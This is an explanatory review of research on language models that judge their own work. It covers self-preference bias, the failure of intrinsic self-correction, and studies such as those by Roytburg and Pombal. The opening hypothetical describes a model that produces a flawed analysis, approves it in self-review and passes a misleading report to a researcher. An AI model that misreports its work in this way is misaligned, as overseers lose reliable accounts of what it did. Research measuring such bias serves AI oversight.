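# Self-preference bias and the limits of intrinsic self-correction in language models

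## Two findings about models that check their own work

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use these models to check work as well as write it. A model may grade answers on a benchmark, comment on a draft, or decide which of two answers a training process should reward. Often the model checks its own work or that of a closely related model. Two bodies of research bear on whether these checks can be trusted. In the first, researchers have found that in many settings models rate their own output above that of other models, a tendency called self-preference. In the second, they have usually found that a model can seldom improve its answer to a reasoning problem by reviewing it, unless it receives outside information.

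Suppose a researcher gives a model the results of an experiment and asks whether a new training method reduced errors. The model writes a script, runs it, and reports that errors fell by a fifth. But the script drops every run that crashed, and most of the crashes happened under the new method. The pipeline then prompts the same model to review the analysis. The model approves the sample size and suggests a clearer label on one axis and a sentence on limitations, but doesn't mention the dropped runs. It makes those changes, and the researcher receives a report with a note that the analysis passed review.

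Here the loop failed at the verdict, because the model accepted a wrong analysis. It could also have failed at the repair. A model that noticed the odd number of runs might have edited the text to match the script instead of changing the script. It might also have mistaken a correct part of the analysis for an error and made it wrong. The researcher at the end of the pipeline would see much the same document in all these cases.

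Loops like this are in daily use. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal software product in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, makes a change, reviews it, requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and repeats the cycle "until all agent reviewers are satisfied". The team merged roughly 1,500 changes, which engineers could read beforehand but did not have to. Codex also starts the application, works through the interface and reads the logs, so a change that breaks the product has a fair chance of being caught even if the reviewing agents approve it. A written analysis of an experiment often can't be tested in a comparable way.

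### Generator, judge and critic

The generator is the model that produces an answer, a piece of code or a research result. A judge scores an output or chooses between outputs. A critic looks for faults in an output so that it can be revised, usually by the generator. One model can fill all three roles, as in the loop above, but it may not be equally good at them.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) gives an early way to measure the three abilities separately. The baseline is the average quality of a single answer from the generator. The generator then produces many answers, and the judge picks one. A second pick is based on how severe the critic's objections are. If the judge's pick is better than the average answer, the judge improves on the generator alone. If the critic's pick is worse than the judge's, the model's scores reflect faults that its written criticism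 leaves out. In this comparison, people checked whether the critic's objections were valid, which is help that a critic in a fully automated loop doesn't have.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three forms of evaluation. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. In direct assessment, it sees one output and gives it a numerical score. In rubric-based evaluation, it answers yes or no for each criterion on a list.

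In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the order of the answers can sway the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 24%. Their remedy was to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times. Direct assessment avoids order effects, but a single score can miss small differences, and the scale may shift when the judge changes.

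Rubrics avoid both difficulties and show where an output lost marks, but they depend on their writers to think of the right criteria beforehand. The question "does the analysis account for every run?" would have exposed the dropped crashes, but only if someone had thought to include it. Grading with a rubric can also still require opinion. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has more than 48,000 criteria, some about accuracy and others about the tone of the reply.

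### What the checker has in front of it

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term intrinsic self-correction for when a model revises its answer using only its own capabilities. External feedback is information that the generator did not supply, such as test results, a proof checker's verdict, retrieved documents, or human comments. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, divide self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. The difference between intrinsic self-correction and correction with external feedback matters most at the feedback stage, where external information usually enters. A failed test, for example, shows that something is wrong and often where.

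Comments from a second model come from outside the generator, and Huang and colleagues count them as external feedback. But if the second model learned from the same data, it may miss the same errors, and its approval then adds little. Models from one developer that share a design, a base model or much of their training form a model family, such as the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. Lineage is the broader term for descent by training, and it also covers a model that learned from another model's output. Pombal and colleagues observe that most current models are probably related in this sense, and that there is no settled way to measure the relationship.

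A pipeline can also vary how much of the earlier conversation the checker sees. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compares four arrangements. In the first, the model reviews its work in the session that produced it, where it can see the whole history. In the second, it reviews the work again in that session, where it can also see its first review. The other two use a new session, where the reviewer sees either the finished work and the original instructions or the finished work alone. Checking in a fresh context means using a new session like these, where the judge or critic sees the work but not the conversation behind it.

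Song argues for a fresh context because the session history anchors the reviewer. A model that has just read its own reasons for a decision tends to find the decision reasonable. The new session adds no information, so revision that relies on it alone remains intrinsic. It can even remove useful information. A fresh critic that sees only the final report on the training experiment cannot learn that the script dropped the crashed runs, whereas a critic in the original session can see the script.

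Zheng and colleagues ran a small test that shows how strongly nearby text can influence a model's verdict. They gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to work out the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, but with the candidate answers in view, it often copied their mistakes into its own working. The failures fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then showed it its own solution as a reference. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, but the results are a reason not to treat a wrong verdict as proof that the model lacks the knowledge to reach the right one.

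### Where the two findings began

Research on self-preference grew out of a study by Zheng and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a model could stand in for the people who rate chatbots. They wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and compared the votes of model judges with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This was a very good result for a cheap substitute, and model judges have since become standard practice.

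Zheng and colleagues also looked for "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. Compared with the human votes, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges that favoured themselves also favoured some other models, and because the data were limited and the differences small, they wrote that the study "cannot determine" whether the bias exists. They saw no easy way to run a controlled test, because rewriting an answer in another model's style is likely to change its quality.

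Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the difficulty into a formula. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's own answer and a rival answer, and let b be the extra credit that the judge gives its own. The probability that the judge picks its own answer is then

P = σ(δ + b),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. If the two answers are equally good and b is 0.4, the judge picks its own about 60% of the time. If the judge has no bias at all but its answer is better by 0.4, it also picks its own about 60% of the time. The win rate alone cannot tell these cases apart.

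Human votes help because they give an outside estimate of δ, but people and models may also differ in taste. A judge that favors long answers, and also writes them, will seem to prefer its own work even if authorship plays no part. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a rephrased copy of a list each already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%.

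Research on self-correction started with a more hopeful result. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a method in which a single model writes an answer, comments on it, revises it using the comments, and repeats, without further training. They reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over direct answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and of up to 13 points in code generation with an older OpenAI programming model. It seemed that a model could often recognise and fix flaws in its first attempt.

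Kamoi and colleagues found that in several Self-Refine tasks the prompt for the first answer was weak or plainly wrong, with mislabeled examples, while the prompts for revision were sound. Some of the gain therefore came from making up for a poor first prompt. Another task was to write a sentence containing a given set of words, which is easy to check by looking for the words. Mathematics was harder from the outset. According to Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Madaan and colleagues had themselves found self-correction weak on a mathematics dataset.

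### Why one finding does not settle the other

Self-preference is a bias in how a model judges its own work, whereas self-correction may fail either because the model misjudges its work or because it can't fix the errors it finds. A model might overrate its own essays relative to another model's and still revise one well when given a specific criticism. A model without this bias might correctly identify a gap in its own proof but be unable to fix it.

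Tyen and colleagues tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step in each. They then asked five models to locate that step. GPT-4 did best, with 53% overall, although untrained people agreed almost perfectly on the same material. But when the researchers told a model where the mistake was and had it correct its work, results improved on all five tasks, with little damage to answers that were already right. The scores are for 2023 models and don't measure how well current ones find mistakes. The experiment does show that a model can be good at fixing errors it is poor at noticing, so when a model does both and the result is bad, the result alone doesn't show which ability needs improving.

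The two problems also arise at different points in a pipeline. When a model compares its first draft with its second, self-preference gives it no obvious reason to choose one over the other, because it wrote both. Self-preference matters when the model compares its draft with someone else's or decides whether its own work is good enough to pass. Training can reinforce the bias if the model's own verdicts supply the reward, because the model then learns to produce more of what it already prefers.

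An answer key, meaning a correct answer known independently of the models, would limit the damage from both. A pipeline with a key doesn't have to rely on the judge's opinion and can reject a revision that made things worse. But people mostly turn to model judges because they have no key, as Pombal and colleagues point out. Without one, a biased approval and a botched repair can both pass into the next step of the work with nothing in the pipeline to catch them.

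### How researchers test these claims

To study the bias, researchers therefore often use tasks with objectively checkable answers, such as mathematics, programming problems with tests, or instructions that a short program can verify, like a ban on commas. They can count cases of harmful self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own output even though it is worse or wrong. Because a lenient judge overlooks mistakes in any model's work, Pombal and colleagues divide the rate at which a judge overrates its own work by the rate at which it overrates the work of unrelated models. A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These tests give the firmest evidence, but only for tasks whose answers can be checked objectively.

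For open-ended writing, Chen and colleagues replace the answer key with a "gold judgment", the pooled verdict of three strong models from outside the families being tested, and measure how far the judge departs from it in favour of its own writing. This extends the measurement to essays and advice, but it misses any bias that the three models share with the judge.

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) investigated the cause of self-preference and linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own text. Researchers can also keep a text fixed and change only the author's name, which isolates the effect of the label but not the effect of a familiar style.

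Most work on self-correction compares accuracy before and after revision, and Kamoi and colleagues list several ways this comparison can make self-correction look better than it is. If experimenters use the answer key to stop revision once the answer is right, the model has no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. A careless first prompt makes it easy for the second to improve the answer. Revision also takes several calls to the model, so it should be compared with a method that uses the same amount of computation, such as drawing several independent answers and taking a majority vote.

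When two models check each other, the quantity to measure is error correlation, or how much more often they go wrong on the same items than their error rates alone would produce. The harmful form is false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim. Measuring either one again requires an answer key, but studies of automated research systems, which come closest to the loop with the crashed runs, often lack one. Investigators can make a partial key by planting errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, then counted how many each reviewer caught. The count is exact for the planted errors, but these may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes unprompted.

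## Do judges favour their own answers when the right answer is known?

A model that writes better answers should win more votes, including its own when it is the judge. Its preference for its own answers is therefore a bias only when those answers are not better. With an answer key, researchers can check this for every vote.

### Deserved and harmful self-preference

Suppose a judge and a rival model answer the same 100 questions. For each question, the judge then picks the better answer or declares a tie. The counts below are invented.

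| Who answered correctly | Questions | Judge picks its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | 40 | 38 |
| Only the rival | 10 | 7 |
| Both | 35 | 4 |
| Neither | 15 | 1 |

The judge picks its own answer 50 times. In 38 of those cases, its answer is right and the rival's is wrong, so the preference is deserved. In 7, its answer is wrong and the rival's is right, so the preference is harmful. In the remaining 5, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the answer key gives no reason to prefer either.

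In these votes, the overall rate of self-preference is 50%. On the questions that exactly one model got right, the judge voted for itself 45 times, and 38 of those votes (84%) were correct. But of the 10 questions that only the rival got right, the judge picked its own wrong answer on 7, a harmful rate of 70%. A reader who saw only the 84% would trust this judge much more than one who saw only the 70%.

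The effect on the judge's score is smaller than either number suggests. On the 50 questions where only one of the two models was right, the judge deserved 40 wins and gave itself 45, 10 percentage points too many. It wrongly gave itself 7 wins and wrongly gave its rival 2. A judge that is a stronger generator has fewer losses to turn into wins. If the rival alone had been right on only 2 of the 50 questions, even a harmful rate of 100% would have added just 2 wins.

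### Stronger models and their mistakes

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 11 judges from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Earlier studies had often used a different set of models for each judge, so a high rate of self-preference might only have meant that the other models' answers were weak.

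The judges compared pairs of answers to questions from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and MBPP+ (short Python tasks with automatic tests). The researchers showed the judges each pair in both orders and recorded conflicting verdicts as ties.

Models that were more accurate at a task were also more accurate at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. Stronger models also voted for their own answers more often, and most of those votes were correct. On MATH500, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct, counting only problems that one of the two models had solved. For the largest Qwen and Llama models on the other two tasks, the figure was between 81% and 89%.

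The harmful rate rose with skill as well. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Its overall rates of self-preference were 55% and 52%. The 55% covers all the problems, including the many that both models solved, where a tie is the natural verdict, so the gap between 86% and 55% doesn't measure the size of the bias. The 86% is also compatible with the 97%, because a strong model is rarely wrong on a problem that a weak opponent gets right.

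The 86% harmful rate is evidence that Qwen2.5-72B is poor at catching its own errors, but it is weaker evidence that the model favours its own answers. The model presumably gave those wrong answers because it could not find the right ones, and it may be no better at recognising the right ones when shown them.

### Would the judge accept any wrong answer?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) object in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that harmful self-preference can only occur on questions the judge failed, where it is least able to tell right from wrong. They compare the judge to a student who could not solve a problem and then sees it again as a multiple-choice question. The student may guess, or go by how the options look. A judge that guessed would pick its own wrong answer over the right one about half the time, but it would pick anyone else's wrong answer just as often.

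Their control tests this directly. They start with a question that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer, averaged over both orders. Then they look for another model that also got the question wrong. They put that model's answer in place of the judge's, leave the question and the opponent's correct answer as they were, and record the probability that the judge votes for the substitute. If several models failed the question, they average over all of them. The last step is a subtraction:

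surplus = average of (vote for own wrong answer − vote for another model's wrong answer).

If confusion alone explains the judge's choices, the surplus should be around zero. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues, covering 37,448 evaluations. Their results varied.

| Judge and task | Vote for own wrong answer | Surplus over another model's wrong answer |
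|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, so confusion accounts for most of its harmful rate but not all of it. Llama-3.1-8B was slightly more willing to accept a wrong answer from another model than one of its own. (The 54.1% is lower than the 86% in the original study partly because the measures differ. Roytburg and colleagues average the probabilities behind each vote, whereas the original counts final verdicts.)

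In their abstract, Roytburg and colleagues write that the confound they found "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%". According to the body and conclusion, this means that the control removes, on average, 89.6% of the harmful self-preference they had measured, leaving 10.4%. Their other summary figure, 51%, is the share of results that remain statistically significant with the control in place, where each result is for one judge on one dataset.

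The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions that vary widely. A judge with a negative surplus counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets a judge that keeps much of its bias. On MATH500 the average reduction was almost 99%, yet Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its original rate. Of the 11 judges, two kept a significant surplus on MATH500, seven on MMLU and seven on MBPP+. The control also changed which models looked worst. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest harmful rates before the subtraction and the highest surplus after it.

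Some of these estimates rest on very little data because strong models fail few questions. Roytburg and colleagues list only 20 cases behind the MATH500 figure for Qwen2.5-72B.

### Rubrics that a program can check

In all these experiments, the judge saw its own answer next to a competing one. Pombal and colleagues tested whether the bias persists in rubric-based evaluation with purely objective criteria. They took 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and turned their 5,685 hidden tests into rubric criteria. For each program and each test, the judge had to decide whether the program would pass. The researchers determined the correct answer by running the test.

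The study's 12 judges were newer than those in the earlier studies and included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study measured bias by the ratio described earlier, in which 1 means no self-preference. Ten of the judges had a ratio above 1, and for eight of those ten the difference from 1 was statistically clear. GPT-5's ratio was about 20.

On IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions that a program can check, all but one of the judges had a ratio above 1, but most ratios were so close to 1 that chance could explain the difference. The bias on IFEval was considerably stronger when judges compared two outputs directly than when they used a rubric.

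A ratio of 20 sounds alarming, and the rates behind it help to put it in proportion.

| Judge | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% (115 of 578) | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% (253 of 853) | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% (1,629 of 2,095) | 57.9% | 1.3 |

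GPT-5 was the most accurate judge in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct, compared with 79% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures. Maverick passed twice that share of its own, and more than twelve times as many in absolute terms. Maverick's ratio is low because it passed other models' failures at nearly the same rate as its own. GPT-5's ratio is high because it passed hardly any of the other models' failures, which makes the denominator small. If it had passed 5% of them, its ratio would have been 7.6.

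How much this matters depends on what the judge is used for. The 128 false passes are just over 2% of the tests, so they would not raise GPT-5's benchmark score by much. For ranking other models' programs, GPT-5 is clearly the better judge of the two. But in a loop where GPT-5 reviews its own code, 38% of the failed tests would get past the review.

Pombal and colleagues considered whether GPT-5's failures might be subtler than other models' and so harder for any judge to spot. They sorted the programs by how often all 12 judges had assessed them correctly. Stronger models' failures did tend to be among the harder programs, but when they compared programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups they highlight. In the easiest of the four, GPT-5 caught all its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio dropped to 1.1 in the hardest of the four, which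 is no evidence of bias.

They also tried a majority vote by a committee of the largest judge from each of five families. The ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 on GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so the committee reduced the bias towards these two models but did not remove it. The drop for GPT-5 is also hard to interpret. The committee included Maverick and Gemma 3 27B, which each wrongly passed at least half of the failed tests from unrelated models. Adding such lenient members can lower the ratio by making the committee more lenient towards every model, even if it catches no more of GPT-5's failures. We cannot tell from the ratio alone whether this happened or the committee caught more of those failures. A majority vote is also wrong whenever most members make the same mistake.

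In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found similar results for image captions. All 12 models scored their own captions relatively high, and combining judges reduced the bias.

### Essays, advice and other work without a key

*Beyond the Surface*, by a separate team (Chen, Wang and colleagues), compares judges' verdicts on open-ended writing with a gold judgment from three outside models. It measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives them. On 100 pairs of answers, the gold judgment agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. That is rather low for single items, but the overall win rates were close, at 66% for the gold judgment and 63% for the humans.

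One of their comparisons shows why the gold judgment is useful. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while the gold judgment gave them 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself. Without the gold judgment, it would have appeared to mildly favour itself, because Llama-3.1-70B, judging the same answers, gave Qwen's 50.0%.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models were less biased. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by only 2.1. Chen, Wei and colleagues found the highest harmful rates in the strongest models. These findings seem to conflict because the two teams measured different things. The gold-judgment score is the net effect on a model's win rate, like the 10 extra points in the invented example,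 and it stays small when the model's answer is seldom the worse one. The harmful rate covers only the cases where the model's answer was worse.

The 41.7 points may come from guessing rather than self-preference. A judge that guesses will pick its own answers as winners about half the time. If those answers deserve to win less than a tenth of the time, the judge overrates itself by more than 40 points without favouring any model. The control by Roytburg and colleagues supports this reading. They tested the same small model against the same opponent on the same benchmark, a set of everyday requests called AlpacaEval. The small model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time.

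Pombal and colleagues tested judges on the medical conversations of HealthBench, using the majority verdict of five large judges as the reference. They adjusted for each judge's general strictness and measured how far it overrated its own answers on a 100-point scale. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model in the study, overrated its answers the most, by almost 11 points. GPT-5 overrated its own by 4.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5, while Llama 4 Maverick did not overrate its own. Self-preference was strongest on criteria about communication and emergency referrals.

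Four or five points could decide which of two leading models comes first on a benchmark. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the reference included votes from each judge's own model family. When Pombal and colleagues left those votes out, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for pairs of equally good answers. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval requests and had GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. As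 a baseline, they subtracted how often the same judge chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, favoured its own answers most strongly. It chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most strongly, choosing its own both times in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%.

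Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models could judge at all. They gave each one 100 pairs in which one answer was better by at least 2.5 points, and 13 of the 20 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of those 13 favoured their own answers by a substantial margin. LongCat-Flash-Chat was both the most accurate of the 20 and the most biased. This is evidence that a judge can tell good answers from bad and still not be neutral when the answers are close.

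Yang and colleagues call these six models "Machiavellian", but the experiment provides no evidence about strategy or intent. A simpler explanation is that a judge may write in the style it favours. The baseline does not rule this out, because the designated answer in a baseline pair is no more likely than the other to be in that style. Subtracting the baseline therefore corrects for order effects but not for style preference.

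These studies make it hard to call any one model simply biased or unbiased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred other models' answers to everyday requests. It was too generous to its own failures on code, and its ratio on HealthBench was close to 1. A team that wants to use a model as a judge would have to measure the model's bias on the team's own kind of task.

### Does longer reasoning reduce the bias?

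In the main experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the judges gave a verdict straight away. When the researchers asked them to reason step by step first, harmful rates fell. The rates were lowest for judges that DeepSeek had trained to write out long chains of reasoning, and the relative improvement was greater on MATH500 and MBPP+ than on MMLU. The DeepSeek-trained judges used the same kinds of base model as the others but had additional training, so the length of their reasoning was not the only difference.

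Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step condition with their control, with mixed results. On MMLU, reasoning raised the rate at which four of the five judges voted for their own wrong answers, but it reduced the surplus over the rate for other models' wrong answers for all five. On MATH500, the surplus rose for three of the five, including Qwen2.5-14B, where it went from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The runs with and without reasoning covered different numbers of cases, so some of these changes could be due to the difference in cases.

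Other tests give little reason to expect more reasoning to remove the bias. Pombal and colleagues varied GPT-5's reasoning effort on IFEval and found ratios of 1.7 at low effort, 1.5 at medium and 1.6 at high, all with wide margins of error. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct verdicts rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to about 1.6.

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared how three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base judged open-ended answers. The ordinary version overrated itself by 2.6 points and one reasoning version by 4.8. Another reasoning version overrated itself by 0.6 points, but it deserved 92% of its wins, which left little room for overrating. When Yang and colleagues asked four of their most biased judges to explain their reasoning before the verdict, the bias rose slightly in some cases.

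These results conflict less than they seem to. If the judge can work out the answer to a question, reasoning gives it another chance to do so. It then makes fewer wrong judgments of every kind, including about its own answers, which lowers the harmful rate. The ratio and the surplus measure whether the judge is more lenient with its own errors than with other models' errors. If reasoning helps it catch other models' mistakes more than its own, the ratio rises even as the judge improves. For open-ended writing, there may be no answer to work out, and more reasoning may only produce a longer justification for the same preference.

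How judges are asked to compare answers may affect the bias more than how much they reason. Yang and colleagues had the four judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, and by 70% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, while the judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers.

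### What survives the controls

The substitution test of Roytburg and colleagues does not rule out consistency as an explanation for a judge's preference for its own answers. Suppose a judge answered C to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A, and the substitute answer is B. If the judge still rates C as correct, it will prefer its own answer to A more often than it prefers B to A. This consistency would appear as extra preference for its own answer even if authorship had no effect on its choices.

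Roytburg and colleagues therefore reran the test using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, only three of the 11 judges still showed a surplus: Llama-3.3-70B (13 points), Qwen2.5-32B (12) and Qwen2.5-72B (8). All three are among the larger models in the study, which fits the earlier finding that the problem grows with capability.

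But a large model's wrong answers may also be more persuasive than those of the smaller models that supplied some of the substitutes. In another check, the researchers took substitutes only from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. The surplus for Qwen2.5-72B was again about 8 points, with a standard error of nearly 4, and for the other two judges it was no more than one standard error above zero. So for these 2024 models, the evidence that a judge gives extra credit to its own wrong answers is limited to a modest effect in a few large models.

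The evidence on GPT-5 is stronger. Pombal and colleagues compared how it judged its own code and one other model's code on tests that both programs had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The ratio was 7 for GPT-oss-120B and 12 for Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model. Each comparison used between 209 and 247 tests, and the lower bound of every ratio's margin of error was above 3. Harder tests or a generally lenient judge could not easily explain differences this large.

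They could still arise without any favouritism. GPT-5 may have failed a test because it misunderstood what the program should do with an empty list. When it reads the program later, it may misunderstand the same point again and see nothing wrong. Claude's program might fail the same test because of an ordinary slip, which GPT-5 would notice. GPT-5 would then accept its own faulty program and reject Claude's, even if the author's name and style had no effect on its judgement.

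The user is left with the bug either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the judge is responding to the style of its own writing, disguising that style may help. If it is repeating its own misunderstanding, disguise will not help, and the program needs either a checker that does not share the misunderstanding or someone to run the test.

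## Recognition and familiarity as causes of self-preference

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why a judge might favour its own answer even when the answers are unlabelled. The recognition explanation is that the judge can distinguish its own writing from other text and rates it higher as a result. The familiarity explanation is that the judge favours any text it can easily predict, and its own text is usually the easiest to predict.

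If recognition causes the bias, disguising the judge's writing should remove it. If familiarity causes it, other models that write similarly will get the same advantage, so stopping a model from judging its own work isn't enough.

### Can models recognise their own writing?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested the recognition explanation on news summaries. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 articles that already had human-written summaries. They showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which one the model had written. For each question, the score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair.

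GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human-written ones. Panickssery and colleagues collected 900 human judgments to check whether the summaries deserved this preference. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries considerably more strongly than people did.

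Recognition was much worse when a model saw only one summary and had to say whether it was the author. GPT-4 nearly always said no, giving an average probability of 4% to having written its own summaries and 20% to having written Llama 2's. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that later models did about as well as chance when asked which of ten models had written a text.

A model may still have internal information about authorship that doesn't show in its answers. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish a model's own summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short, using the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads). But this is easier than telling two models apart, which a judge would have to do to favour itself over another model.

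### Does better recognition cause more self-preference?

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better. Each training example was a pair of summaries in which the model's own was the correct choice. After training on 500 articles, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Their self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, and training on articles from one news source had the same effect on articles from another.

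As a check, the researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and still others to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. All these models fell on the same line. The researchers also checked that fine-tuning hadn't made the models' summaries better.

This does not isolate recognition as the cause. The recognition and preference questions look almost the same to the model, since each shows two summaries and asks for a "1" or a "2". A model that has learned to choose its own summary when asked which one it wrote may keep choosing it when asked which is better. The control tasks don't rule this out. Suppose a model learns to pick the longer summary whatever the question. If its own summaries tend to be longer, its recognition and preference scores will rise together even though it doesn't recognise its own writing. Panickssery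 and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments support the causal claim "without fully validating it".

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post about the study, jimrandomh suggested a cause that doesn't require recognition. To evaluate an answer to a subjective question, a model in effect answers the question again and compares the results. Two answers from the same model are more likely to agree than answers from two different models, so the model will tend to approve its own. A person would do the same if they marked their own test a month later without knowing whose it was. In the summary task, a model that treats the cost of a project as the main news will probably mention the cost in its own summary and then mark down one that leaves it out.

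Correlated opinions could explain the recognition scores too. A model asked which summary it wrote may pick the one it would have written, which is also the one it thinks is better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Davidson and colleagues, using a different set of prompts, in which models showed no consistent self-recognition and chose whichever answer they thought best, regardless of who had written it. If this also explains the correlation that Panickssery and colleagues found, then preference causes the apparent recognition rather than the reverse.

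### Text that is easy to predict

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing one. It can also read a finished text and report how probable it found each word. Perplexity summarises these probabilities in one number. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

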